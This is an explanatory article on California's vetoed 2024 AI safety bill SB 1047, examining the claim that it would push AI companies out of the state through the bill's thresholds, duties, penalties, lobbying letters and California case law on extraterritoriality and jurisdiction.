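# Claims that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California

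## SB 1047 and the developers it would have covered

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. One of the main arguments against it, the relocation claim, was that it would cause AI companies, founders or engineers to leave California or start elsewhere. Supporters replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so a company would gain nothing by moving.

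Whether the claim or the reply is stronger depends on which developers the bill would have covered, what it would have required of them, and what penalties they could have faced for a violation. It also depends on what "leave" means, since an AI company can operate in several states at once.

### The bill's path to the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August in response to advice from industry. The changes removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024),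 gives the vote as 48 to 16. The Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Two press releases from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, instead give 49–15 for the Assembly and 29–9 for the Senate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models.

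### Covered models and covered developers

SB 1047 would have applied to companies based on the models they trained. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines two kinds of "covered model". A newly trained model counted if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on additional data, counted if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In both cases, the developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost.

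The bill would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. At higher prices, any model over the compute threshold would also have been over the cost threshold. At lower prices, a model could have passed the compute threshold without being covered. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the amount of training that escaped the bill, and would not by itself have brought in smaller companies.

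From 1 January 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, would have set the compute thresholds by regulation and revised them every year. If it had failed to act, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which were set in the statute and would have risen with inflation from 2026. Even if it had lowered the compute thresholds, the bill would not have covered a new model that cost $20 million to train.

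SB 1047 defined a "developer" as any "person" who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the thresholds. "Person" included individuals, companies, associations and any other nongovernmental organization. The definition did not mention revenue, number of employees or location. A start-up that rented access to another company's model to build a legal assistant would have had no duties as a developer, because it would not have trained or fine-tuned a model.

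The bill would have left the original developer with some responsibility for "covered model derivatives". These include unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the compute threshold but at a cost above $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was not a covered model, and the fine-tuning did not make it a derivative. That may have been a drafting error. Either way, a small company adapting a large model would not have become a covered developer.

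SB 1047 also set rules for operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to collect identifying information, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources in use. These rules applied to cloud companies and data centers, some of which would never have trained a covered model themselves.

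### What covered developers would have had to do

Most of the duties referred to "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

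| Duty | When it arose | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Before training | Protect the model against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification |
| Shutdown capability | Before training | Be able to stop training promptly, and to stop the model and every derivative under the developer's control |
| Safety and security protocol | Before training, with a yearly review | Write down the safeguards, the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown; publish a redacted copy |
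| Assessment | Before release, or before any use beyond training and evaluation | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm; keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Independent audit | Every year from 1 January 2026 | Hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted report |
| Statement of compliance | Within 30 days of first release or use, then yearly | Send the Attorney General a statement with the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
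| Incident report | Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection | Throughout | Let employees take concerns to the state without retaliation; run an anonymous internal channel |

SB 1047 would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The general standard for developers was "reasonable care". In applying it, a court would have considered, among other things, the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models.

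The shutdown duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that published its model for anyone to download would not have had to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines. The protocol would still have had to address what outsiders might do with the model, including whether they could modify it in ways that enabled critical harm. That would probably have been the harder requirement for companies that publish their models.

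The bill would not have applied where its requirements strictly conflicted with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal government body, but it would still have covered other uses of the same model.

### What a violation could have cost

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General bring civil actions for violations. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the bottom of the covered range, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

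This penalty would have applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that filed a statement late, with no harm and no imminent threat, would not have faced it, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance and award attorney's fees.

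In addition to the percentage-based penalty, the Attorney General could seek monetary and punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. A $10 million penalty is one-fiftieth of the $500 million in damage that a cyberattack had to cause to meet the bill's definition of critical harm. A company worried about the worst case would have had more reason to fear the damages than the penalty. In ordinary years, the larger cost would have been writing protocols and paying auditors.

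Cluster operators would have faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million in total for related violations.

An enforcement provision in SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. A parent company therefore could not safely have counted on avoiding liability by putting a risky model into a subsidiary with no money.

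### Five ways for a developer to be in California

A hypothetical AI company is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco. Half of its researchers live in the Bay Area and the others in Seattle and London. It trains its models in a rented data center in Iowa and sells subscriptions in every American state. There are at least five correct ways to say where this company is, based on its incorporation, head office, staff, model training or customers.

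The place of incorporation is the state under whose law the company exists. The company need not have any employees there, and it can change its place of incorporation without moving anyone. The headquarters is where senior management runs the business. Counts of "California companies" are usually based on headquarters, and newspapers that report a company has moved tend to mean that its headquarters has moved.

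A company can move its official headquarters and keep most of its engineers in the old city, so where its staff work is a separate matter. Of the bill's duties, whistleblower protection was the most closely tied to the workplace, since it concerned employees, contractors and the notices a developer had to give them. Training happens wherever the computers are, often far from the people who design the model. The bill required cybersecurity, shutdown capability and the protocol to be in place before training began, but it did not specify where training had to happen. The last location is the market, meaning the places where people can buy or use the model. The assessment and the ban on unreasonably risky releases both concerned making a model available, and neither named a territory.

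The relocation claim is mostly about headquarters and staff, while supporters' reply is about the California market. The two arguments may not address each other, because a company could move its head office and all its engineers to Texas and still sell in California, or stop selling there without moving anyone. Founders of a new company are in a different position because they have no office or workforce to move.

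Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, gave the same number for Forbes's list of the top 50 in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Few companies on such a list would have spent $100 million on a single training run. The developers most likely to be covered were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all based in the Bay Area, and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both based in Washington State, were also candidates. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

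## Who said companies would leave California, and what they predicted

Opponents of SB 1047 made the claim that companies would leave California mainly in letters and campaign material between June and August 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly. They included think tanks, trade associations, a venture capital firm, members of Congress and OpenAI, which was the only one of them likely to be covered by the bill as a developer.

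Some critics expected companies to incorporate elsewhere, while others expected engineers to leave or founders to start companies in other states. Some wrote that this "could" happen, and others wrote that it would. Several also objected to provisions that Wiener removed on 15 August, before the final votes.

### From the June coalition letter to OpenAI's

In June, ten policy advocates, most of them from free-market think tanks, sent Wiener and the legislature a joint letter. They argued that the cost of complying with safety guidance from several sources and paying fees to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, "could drive businesses out of California" and discourage new start-ups from forming. They added that California had a budget deficit and depended heavily on taxing capital gains, so losing even a few AI start-ups could hurt the state's finances. They did not estimate how many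 businesses would leave.

The technology trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated campaign page, that the bill would encourage tech companies to "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. Its most specific reason was a rule that developers certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, which in California can mean up to four years in prison. The group called this "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Wiener's August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

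Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 companies that develop AI, gave the longest version of the argument on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that SB 1047 "threatens to be another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California". He was replying to a letter in which Wiener had accused the firm of fearmongering.

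Ramaswamy also made a narrower prediction about the requirement to have a shutdown capability before training. He argued that developers could not know in advance whether a model would be covered, so they would have to build a "kill switch" into every model, which hackers could then exploit. He thought it "likely" that developers would build their products outside California instead. His claim that developers could not know in advance is doubtful, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing has to plan the training run and reserve the hardware, so it would usually know whether it would cross the thresholds.

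The firm saw another risk in regulating development itself, because the bill would have applied even to models that were never sold. It also argued that the bill would not have reached developers outside the state, a claim Wiener disputed.

On 6 August 2024, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee (NVCA, 2024). It argued that compliance burdens small teams most and "will only serve to encourage developers to relocate" to other states or countries. It also made nearly the same tax argument as the June coalition, citing the state's budget deficit and reliance on capital gains.

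Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the next day. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate in other jurisdictions or not release models in California. Lofgren called this "not entirely speculative," citing Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe, but gave no example of a company incorporating elsewhere to avoid a safety law. Of the ways a company could leave, incorporating elsewhere would matter least to California's economy, though Lofgren may have meant something broader, such as moving headquarters.

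Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, repeated the warning in a letter to Newsom on 15 August. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters, quotes their warning, which is worded almost identically to Lofgren's.

Four days later, after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, acknowledging improvements but still opposing the bill. Their prediction was now narrower and more tentative. "There is a worry", they wrote, that weakening open-source development in California would move much of that work to another jurisdiction. Anyone can download and modify open-source models.

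OpenAI (2024) made the least hedged prediction by any company or politician in the debate's last weeks. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" for better opportunities elsewhere. Kwon offered no evidence. He also quoted Lofgren's warning about incorporation and agreed with it. He described OpenAI as a San Francisco company but did not write that it would move or that any of its staff had threatened to. The company wanted federal regulation instead, which companies could not avoid by moving to another state.

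SB 1047 would have put duties on companies, so it would not have given most engineers a direct reason to leave. Its main provision for them was whistleblower protection. For OpenAI's prediction to come true, employers would probably have had to move jobs out of California first, or investors would have had to fund new companies elsewhere. OpenAI did not say which it expected.

Press coverage made the claim sound more definite. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that OpenAI claimed companies would leave California, although Kwon's prediction was about engineers and entrepreneurs. Wiener called the idea a "tired argument" and said the bill would apply to any business serving Californians.

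On 23 August a business coalition sent Assembly members the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*. The coalition said that 35 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California (Newsom's figure was 32) and argued that the bill threatened the state's "footing" as their home. It did not predict that any of these companies would leave California. The only departures it warned of were by data center customers, who it thought might leave American cloud providers because of the bill's identity checks.

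### What the writers expected to leave

| Date in 2024 | Who | What would leave or fail to form | How sure | Version of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Coalition of policy advocates | Businesses; new start-ups | "Could" | Before the August amendments |
| Undated | Chamber of Progress | Tech companies and their tax revenue | "Surefire" | Before |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Tech companies; development work | "Threatens"; "likely" | Before |
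| 6 August | NVCA | Developers; start-ups | "Will" encourage moves | Before |
| 7 August | Representative Lofgren | Place of incorporation | "Real risk" | Before |
| 15 August | Eight House Democrats | Place of incorporation | "Real risk" | Before |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Open-source development | "A worry" | After |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Engineers and entrepreneurs | "Would" | After |
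| 23 August | California Chamber of Commerce | None (a threat to the state's lead) | No prediction of departures | After |

Only two of these predictions, one by Lofgren and Eshoo and one by OpenAI, were about roughly the bill that the legislature passed. The earlier ones may still have been right, since the auditing, reporting and liability provisions remained in the bill, but some of the reasons given for them no longer applied. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, whose fees were part of the June coalition's argument. Andreessen Horowitz had also objected that the division could change the definition of a covered model as it liked. In the final bill, a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

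Some letters responded to outdated versions of the bill. NVCA quoted a rule about models with a "hazardous capability" and a penalty based on the cost of developing a model, excluding labor. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had quoted newer language about "critical harms" and a penalty based only on computing costs. The bill had also changed in June. The blogger thezvi, who favored the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a new definition of covered models had severely weakened it.

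The eight predictions of departure also shouldn't be counted as eight separate judgments about what companies would do, because some of them shared wording. NVCA shared several phrases and a tax argument with the June coalition. The eight House members reused Lofgren's sentence, and OpenAI then quoted Lofgren. Such copying is normal in a lobbying campaign, and people who copy a warning may well believe it.

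Two of the writers represented investors, but neither predicted that venture capital would move to other states. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would hinder investment in AI, which is a claim about the amount of investment, not its location. If founders did start companies in Texas or New York, investment would presumably follow them.

### The evidence from earlier moves and rankings

Most of the economic evidence for the relocation claim came from Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener had written that San Francisco had recovered quickly and that its importance to technology would not change. Ramaswamy responded by citing three companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states, and rankings of where tech businesses and jobs were growing.

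The clearest company example is Tesla, whose headquarters Elon Musk announced in October 2021 would move from Palo Alto to Austin, Texas. The second example, which Ramaswamy called HP, was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which split from HP Inc. in 2015 and announced in December 2020 that it would move its headquarters to Houston. According to the headline of the news article Ramaswamy cited, the reasons were to save costs and recruit talent.

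In April 2021 Apple announced a $1 billion campus in North Carolina for 3,000 employees, but it kept its headquarters in Cupertino. The expansion may show that Apple preferred to put new jobs outside California, which is a loss to the state if those jobs would otherwise have gone there.

These examples show that large technology companies can move their headquarters out of California, and that the state's costs can be a reason. They are weaker evidence about SB 1047, because all three companies announced their moves more than two years before Wiener introduced the bill, and none was moving to escape a safety law for a particular product. Cost of living and wages affect every employee in the state, every year, whereas SB 1047 would have added protocols, audits and a liability risk for a few very large developers.

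The rankings came from a March 2024 report by CompTIA, a technology trade association. California ranked ninth among the states by number of new tech businesses in 2023. San Francisco and San Jose were not among the top ten metropolitan areas for net tech job gains between 2022 and 2023, and both lost tech jobs.

The figure for new businesses is the most relevant to the prediction that founders would start companies elsewhere. Ninth place is low for a state with such a large technology sector. But the ranking covers one year and every kind of tech business, and it does not show how many founders in other states had considered California.

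The employment figures are harder to use because net employment falls when companies lay people off, even if no company or worker moves. Ramaswamy's letter also describes AI as an industry "fueling California-based job creation at record scale". Both statements can be true if AI companies were hiring while other technology companies cut jobs. But then the fall in tech jobs is weak evidence about AI companies, and AI grew despite the regulatory reputation that Ramaswamy described.

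### Whether start-ups had a reason to move

Several of the predictions were about start-ups, and they depend on the bill affecting start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would, because even young AI companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. Ramaswamy noted that many start-ups, including several the firm had invested in, had raised well over that amount to pay for training.

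Money raised is a poor guide to whether the bill would have applied to a start-up. The threshold concerned the computing cost of a single model, and a start-up that raises $150 million may spend it on several models, salaries and the computing needed to serve customers. Some start-ups would still have crossed the threshold.

NVCA's figures suggest that most California AI start-ups would have been far below the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold. The association reported that more than 4,200 AI start-ups in the state had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. For 2024 it gave $31 billion for more than 850 start-ups, or about $36 million each. A few companies raised billions, so the typical start-up raised less than the average, and its entire funding would not have paid for one covered training run.

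Ramaswamy also argued that the bill would cover start-ups that adapted someone else's covered model, because he read the July text as setting no threshold for small modifications. Under the final text, a start-up that made small modifications would not have become a covered developer. It could still have suffered if large developers stopped publishing their models, as Lofgren feared, but moving to another state would not have helped, because the models would have been unavailable there too.

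That leaves founders who hoped to grow into covered developers or feared that the legislature would later widen the law. They had more reason to think about location, and they could move cheaply. None of the letters includes data on how many founders thought this way.

### Whether any developer announced a move

None of these opponents named a company that had decided to leave, and no covered developer appears to have publicly announced plans to move because of SB 1047. OpenAI predicted that others would leave but did not threaten to do so itself.

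Musk announced that summer that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters to Texas, but for reasons other than SB 1047. According to the Assembly Republican Caucus' *Gallagher Statement on Elon Musk Relocating X, SpaceX Headquarters to Texas*, the announcement followed a law on whether schools must tell parents about a student's gender transition. Musk also complained of drug users around X's San Francisco office. His AI developer at the time, xAI, was a separate company, and he endorsed SB 1047 in August.

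James Gallagher, the Republican leader in the Assembly, used the announcement to argue that Newsom was driving businesses away. His statement shows that politicians were already citing headquarters moves as evidence against the governor's policies in general, but it does not support the claim that SB 1047 caused a move.

A developer could have been planning a move privately or threatening one in meetings with legislators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described such talk in a podcast interview at the end of August.

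### How people inside the industry judged the threats

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that some companies had been talking about moving operations out of California. He dismissed the talk of moving headquarters as "just theater" and "just negotiating leverage." He said the bill applied to doing business or deploying models in California, so a new headquarters would have made no difference. He made these remarks on Econ 102's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024), released on 29 August, the day of the Senate's final vote. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* has a transcription.

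Amodei was well placed to judge because Anthropic was likely to be a covered developer and had recently asked for amendments to the bill, then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Once it had reached that view, Anthropic also had a reason to play down its competitors' objections. Amodei did not name the companies or claim to know their plans. He inferred from his reading of the law that they were bluffing, and if he had misread it, a company might have had a real reason to leave. His comment was also about existing companies moving their headquarters, and did not cover the worry about where founders would start new ones.

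Two former OpenAI employees had made a similar argument a week earlier, on 22 August, the day after OpenAI's letter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that fears of a mass exodus "are contrived" and accused OpenAI of using scare tactics. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, so they were not neutral.

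Two of their three reasons were that the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, as Amodei also argued, and that California is the best place in the world to do AI research. They gave no evidence for the second, but many of their opponents agreed with it. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its letter that many of the industry's leading developers and researchers live and work in the state. That concentration makes leaving expensive, but it also means that California had a lot to lose if companies left anyway.

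Their third reason was that OpenAI had "said the same thing" about the European Union's AI Act and nothing had come of it. They cited May 2023 reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had threatened to quit the EU. The comparison is inexact, because OpenAI was an American company considering whether to stop offering a service in Europe, which is closer to withholding than to moving. It still shows that OpenAI had warned of leaving a jurisdiction over AI regulation and then stayed.

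Kokotajlo also told The Nation (2024) that the stifling of AI progress that critics feared would "fail to materialize". Newsom did not sign the bill, so this prediction could not be checked. The magazine's writer also thought an exodus was unlikely, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill on 9 September. OpenAI had expected the bill to drive such people away. The signers were a small, self-selected part of a workforce of many thousands, and supporting the bill did not commit them to staying in the state. But their statement is direct evidence of what some AI engineers thought of SB 1047, and OpenAI had offered no direct evidence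 for its claim that they would leave.

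## Whether moving out of California would have avoided the bill

Amodei, the two former OpenAI employees and The Nation's writer all dismissed talk of an exodus on the grounds that SB 1047 would have applied to anyone doing business in California. Wiener had been making that argument since at least the start of July. If it was right, a developer that moved to Texas but kept its California customers would still have been covered. But the bill's duties did not depend on "doing business in California", and Andreessen Horowitz argued that this omission would let developers avoid the bill by moving.

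No court ruled on the question, because Newsom vetoed the bill. The best guides are how California courts have read other statutes that do not say where they apply, and the constitutional limits on a state's power over people and companies outside its borders.

### Wiener's reply and the words of the bill

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, had written that companies outside the state "will be free from this burden as written", giving innovators "a massive incentive" to leave. Wiener (2024) called this false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July 2024 to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, just as the state's privacy laws do. A lab could avoid the bill only by giving up its business in the state.

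Scott Wiener repeated the point on 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter. "Locating outside of California does not avoid compliance with the bill", he wrote in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office. He added that the technology industry had also predicted departures over the privacy law and that they never happened, but he gave no figures.

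SB 1047's final text has no nexus clause, meaning wording that ties a statute's duties to a state. Its definitions of "developer" and "person" do not mention California, and the sections that set out the duties do not limit them to developers with a connection to the state. The bill also does not exempt developers located elsewhere. The phrase "doing business in California" comes from the sponsor's description of the bill's reach.

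The bill's definition of "critical infrastructure" did refer to territory, covering systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". That wording concerned the people the bill would protect and did not specify who had to comply.

Wiener compared SB 1047 with privacy law, but the California Consumer Privacy Act limits its definition of a regulated business to companies that do business in the state. The legislature had this familiar wording available and did not use it in SB 1047.

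Read literally, the bill would have covered a laboratory in Paris that had never had a Californian customer. A court would probably have looked for some limit. Wiener put that limit at doing business in California, and Andreessen Horowitz put it at conduct within the state. Wiener's letters would not have settled the question, because California courts look for the intent of the legislature as a whole and give little weight to one member's view of a bill, even its author's.

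### Andreessen Horowitz's argument

Ramaswamy answered Wiener's letter for Andreessen Horowitz on 2 August. He argued that a state can legislate only for its own territory and the people and property there. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, courts therefore read a state's statute as not governing conduct outside the state unless the legislature shows that it meant otherwise. SB 1047 did not make its coverage depend on whether a developer did business in California or dealt with Californians. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that the bill would not regulate developers outside California, so developers could avoid its burdens by leaving the state.

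That conclusion is too broad. The presumption concerns where conduct happens, and a company's address is only a rough guide to that. A company headquartered in Austin that sells access to a model in Los Angeles is acting in California, and the presumption would protect it only for what it does elsewhere. Ramaswamy's premises support the narrower claim that a company could escape a duty by moving if the breach would then happen outside the state.

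The August amendments did not add a nexus clause, so this argument applied equally to the text that reached Newsom.

### What California courts do with a statute that names no territory

The federal presumption against extraterritoriality does not apply to state statutes. Each state has its own rule. In *Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality in State Law* (2020), Dodge counted twenty states with such a presumption and nearly as many that had rejected one. California has one, and Ramaswamy cited the leading California case on it.

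That case, the California Supreme Court's *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), concerned a salmon packer with its main office in San Francisco. The company hired Oscar Anderson there for the 1914 season, and he was injured while working in Alaska. A state commission awarded him compensation, but the court annulled the award. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the legislature had the power to cover injuries in Alaska, and asked only whether it had meant to. That intention had to be clearly expressed or reasonably inferable from the act's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

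The compensation statute did not mention the place of injury, but the justices read it as covering only injuries in California, for several reasons. Compensation under the act replaced any other liability for the injury, and the justices did not believe that California's legislature had tried to override Alaska's right to decide who was liable for injuries there. Other parts of the act, such as those on safety inspections, were expressly limited to the state. And in 1915, after Anderson's injury, the legislature had added a section covering residents who were hired in California and injured elsewhere. The court thought this would hardly have been necessary if the original act already covered them.

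This decision supports Andreessen Horowitz's position, because the court declined to apply a protective statute outside California when the statute did not mention territory. But it also suggests that a company's address may matter little. California law did not cover the injury in Alaska even though the packer had an office in San Francisco. By the same reasoning, moving an office to Texas would not exempt a company's sales in California from California law.

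The California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011) is more useful because it involved a software company working across many states. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained Oracle's customers, mostly in their home states. They also worked in California for 20, 74 and 110 days over about three years. They sued for unpaid overtime, and the court reached different conclusions on two parts of their claims.

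The instructors could claim overtime under California law for full days and weeks they worked in the state. The overtime law applied to "any work" and made no exception for nonresidents, and the court declined to create one. They also sought overtime for work in other states under California's unfair competition law, but that claim failed because of the presumption that state law does not apply outside the state. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay instructors overtime, but the court found that this was not enough. The unlawful act was the failure to pay, not the misclassification itself, and the agreed facts did not show that the failure to pay took place in California.

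In *Sullivan*, the court identified the act that broke the law and then asked where it took place. Under that approach, SB 1047's broad definition of "developer" would cover out-of-state companies for what they do in California, but would not by itself cover what they do in Tennessee.

In *Sullivan* the court also repeated the principle that a company operating in many states must ordinarily learn and follow the law of each state where it chooses to do business. The principle came from *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney*, an earlier California Supreme Court case about a brokerage whose Georgia office recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, which was legal in Georgia but not in California. The court applied California law but refused to impose damages for past recordings, because the brokerage could reasonably have been unsure which state's law governed. An out-of-state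 AI developer might have hoped for similar leniency the first time California enforced SB 1047 against it.

A developer that stayed in California could not have escaped the bill by pointing to customers elsewhere. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court allowed investors who traded outside California to use a state remedy against market manipulation because the manipulation was alleged to have happened in California.

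Supporters of SB 1047 could have argued that its purpose overcame the presumption against applying state law outside California. A model trained in Nevada can help someone attack a California power grid as easily as one trained in San Jose, so a law that exempted models trained in Nevada would fail to protect Californians. The bill also instructed courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The court in *Sullivan* reasoned similarly, noting that excluding nonresidents from overtime would encourage employers to bring in cheaper workers from other states.

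Almost any safety law would work better if it applied everywhere, so a court that accepted this argument too readily would leave little of the presumption. A court could also have treated the words "in the state" in the definition of critical infrastructure as a sign that the legislature was thinking only about California, much as the 1916 court relied on neighboring sections. The argument from purpose would have been stronger for models that Californians could use than for models they couldn't.

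### Applying the test to each duty

If a developer had its offices and computers outside California but sold to Californians, and a court applied the presumption in full, the result would vary by duty.

The training duties would have been the easiest to escape. A developer would have breached them by starting a training run without the required precautions, such as a written protocol, and the breach would have occurred where the staff and computers were. If those were in Texas and Tennessee, nothing unlawful would have happened in California when the run began.

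The Attorney General could have argued that a developer that sold a model in California without a protocol was still in breach when it made the sale. The bill defined a protocol as managing the risks of operating a model and giving outsiders access to it, as well as the risks of developing it. The requirement to act before training counts against this argument, although the duty to review the protocol every year supports it.

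The release duties are different, because a developer would have breached them by making a model available. A company in Austin that skipped the assessment and sold subscriptions in Los Angeles would have broken the law by selling there, even though it would have run the tests in Austin. Ignoring the protocol would also have been legally risky, because a court judging whether the company took reasonable care would have considered the protocol's quality.

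The same duties applied to a developer that used a covered model itself for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. If a Texas company used an unreleased model to write its own software, that use would take place in Texas, and under the presumption California would have had little power to regulate it unless it caused harm in the state.

The bill required developers to send statements of compliance and incident reports to California's Attorney General. A failure to file has no obvious location, but it could reasonably be placed where the document was due, which would put the breach in California. This cannot be enough on its own, or any state could regulate anyone in the world by requiring them to send in a form. The link is much stronger for a developer with Californian users. The state would have had a plain interest in learning that someone had stolen the model's weights,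 the numbers that make up a trained model, even if the theft happened in a Tennessee data center.

The annual audit would have checked compliance with the bill's main duties, so a company not subject to the training duties would have had a narrower audit.

Moving staff out of California would have had the clearest effect on the bill's whistleblower protections, because courts tend to tie the state's employment laws to the place of work. *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc* (2020) was a California Supreme Court case about pay statements for flight crews who work across many states. According to Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, the court asked whether the employee's principal place of work was in California, and did not rely on where the employee lived or the employer was based. Ramaswamy cited a 2020 appeal court ruling that denied California labor law protection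 to a nonresident who worked in another state and came to California only periodically.

Researchers who moved to Austin would probably have lost the bill's protection, while those who stayed in San Francisco would have kept it, wherever their employer had its head office. The employer would have saved little, because a company with any researchers left in California would still have needed the notices and the anonymous channel.

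The bill's rules for operators of computing clusters did not mention territory either. An operator with all its machines and staff in Iowa could have made a strong argument that the bill did not cover its dealings there, particularly when the customer was not Californian.

### Bringing an out-of-state developer to court

A court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant, before it can decide whether a developer broke the law. This jurisdiction can be general or specific. General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against a company that is "at home" in its state, which normally means the company is incorporated or has its principal place of business there. Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with the company's own dealings in the state.

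A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would no longer have been at home in California, so the state would have lost general jurisdiction over it. Its sales to Californians would still have supported specific jurisdiction. The leading modern case on specific jurisdiction is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Residents of Montana and Minnesota had been in accidents in vehicles that Ford had first sold elsewhere, and Ford argued that the cases did not arise from anything it had done in those two states. The court held that both states had jurisdiction because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models there, and the claims related closely enough to that business.

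California's courts had already taken a broad view of when out-of-state companies can be sued in the state. In *Snowney v. Harrah's* (2005), the California Supreme Court let a Californian guest sue Nevada hotels in California over an energy surcharge. The hotels had no employees or bank accounts in the state, but they advertised heavily there and drew much of their business from its residents.

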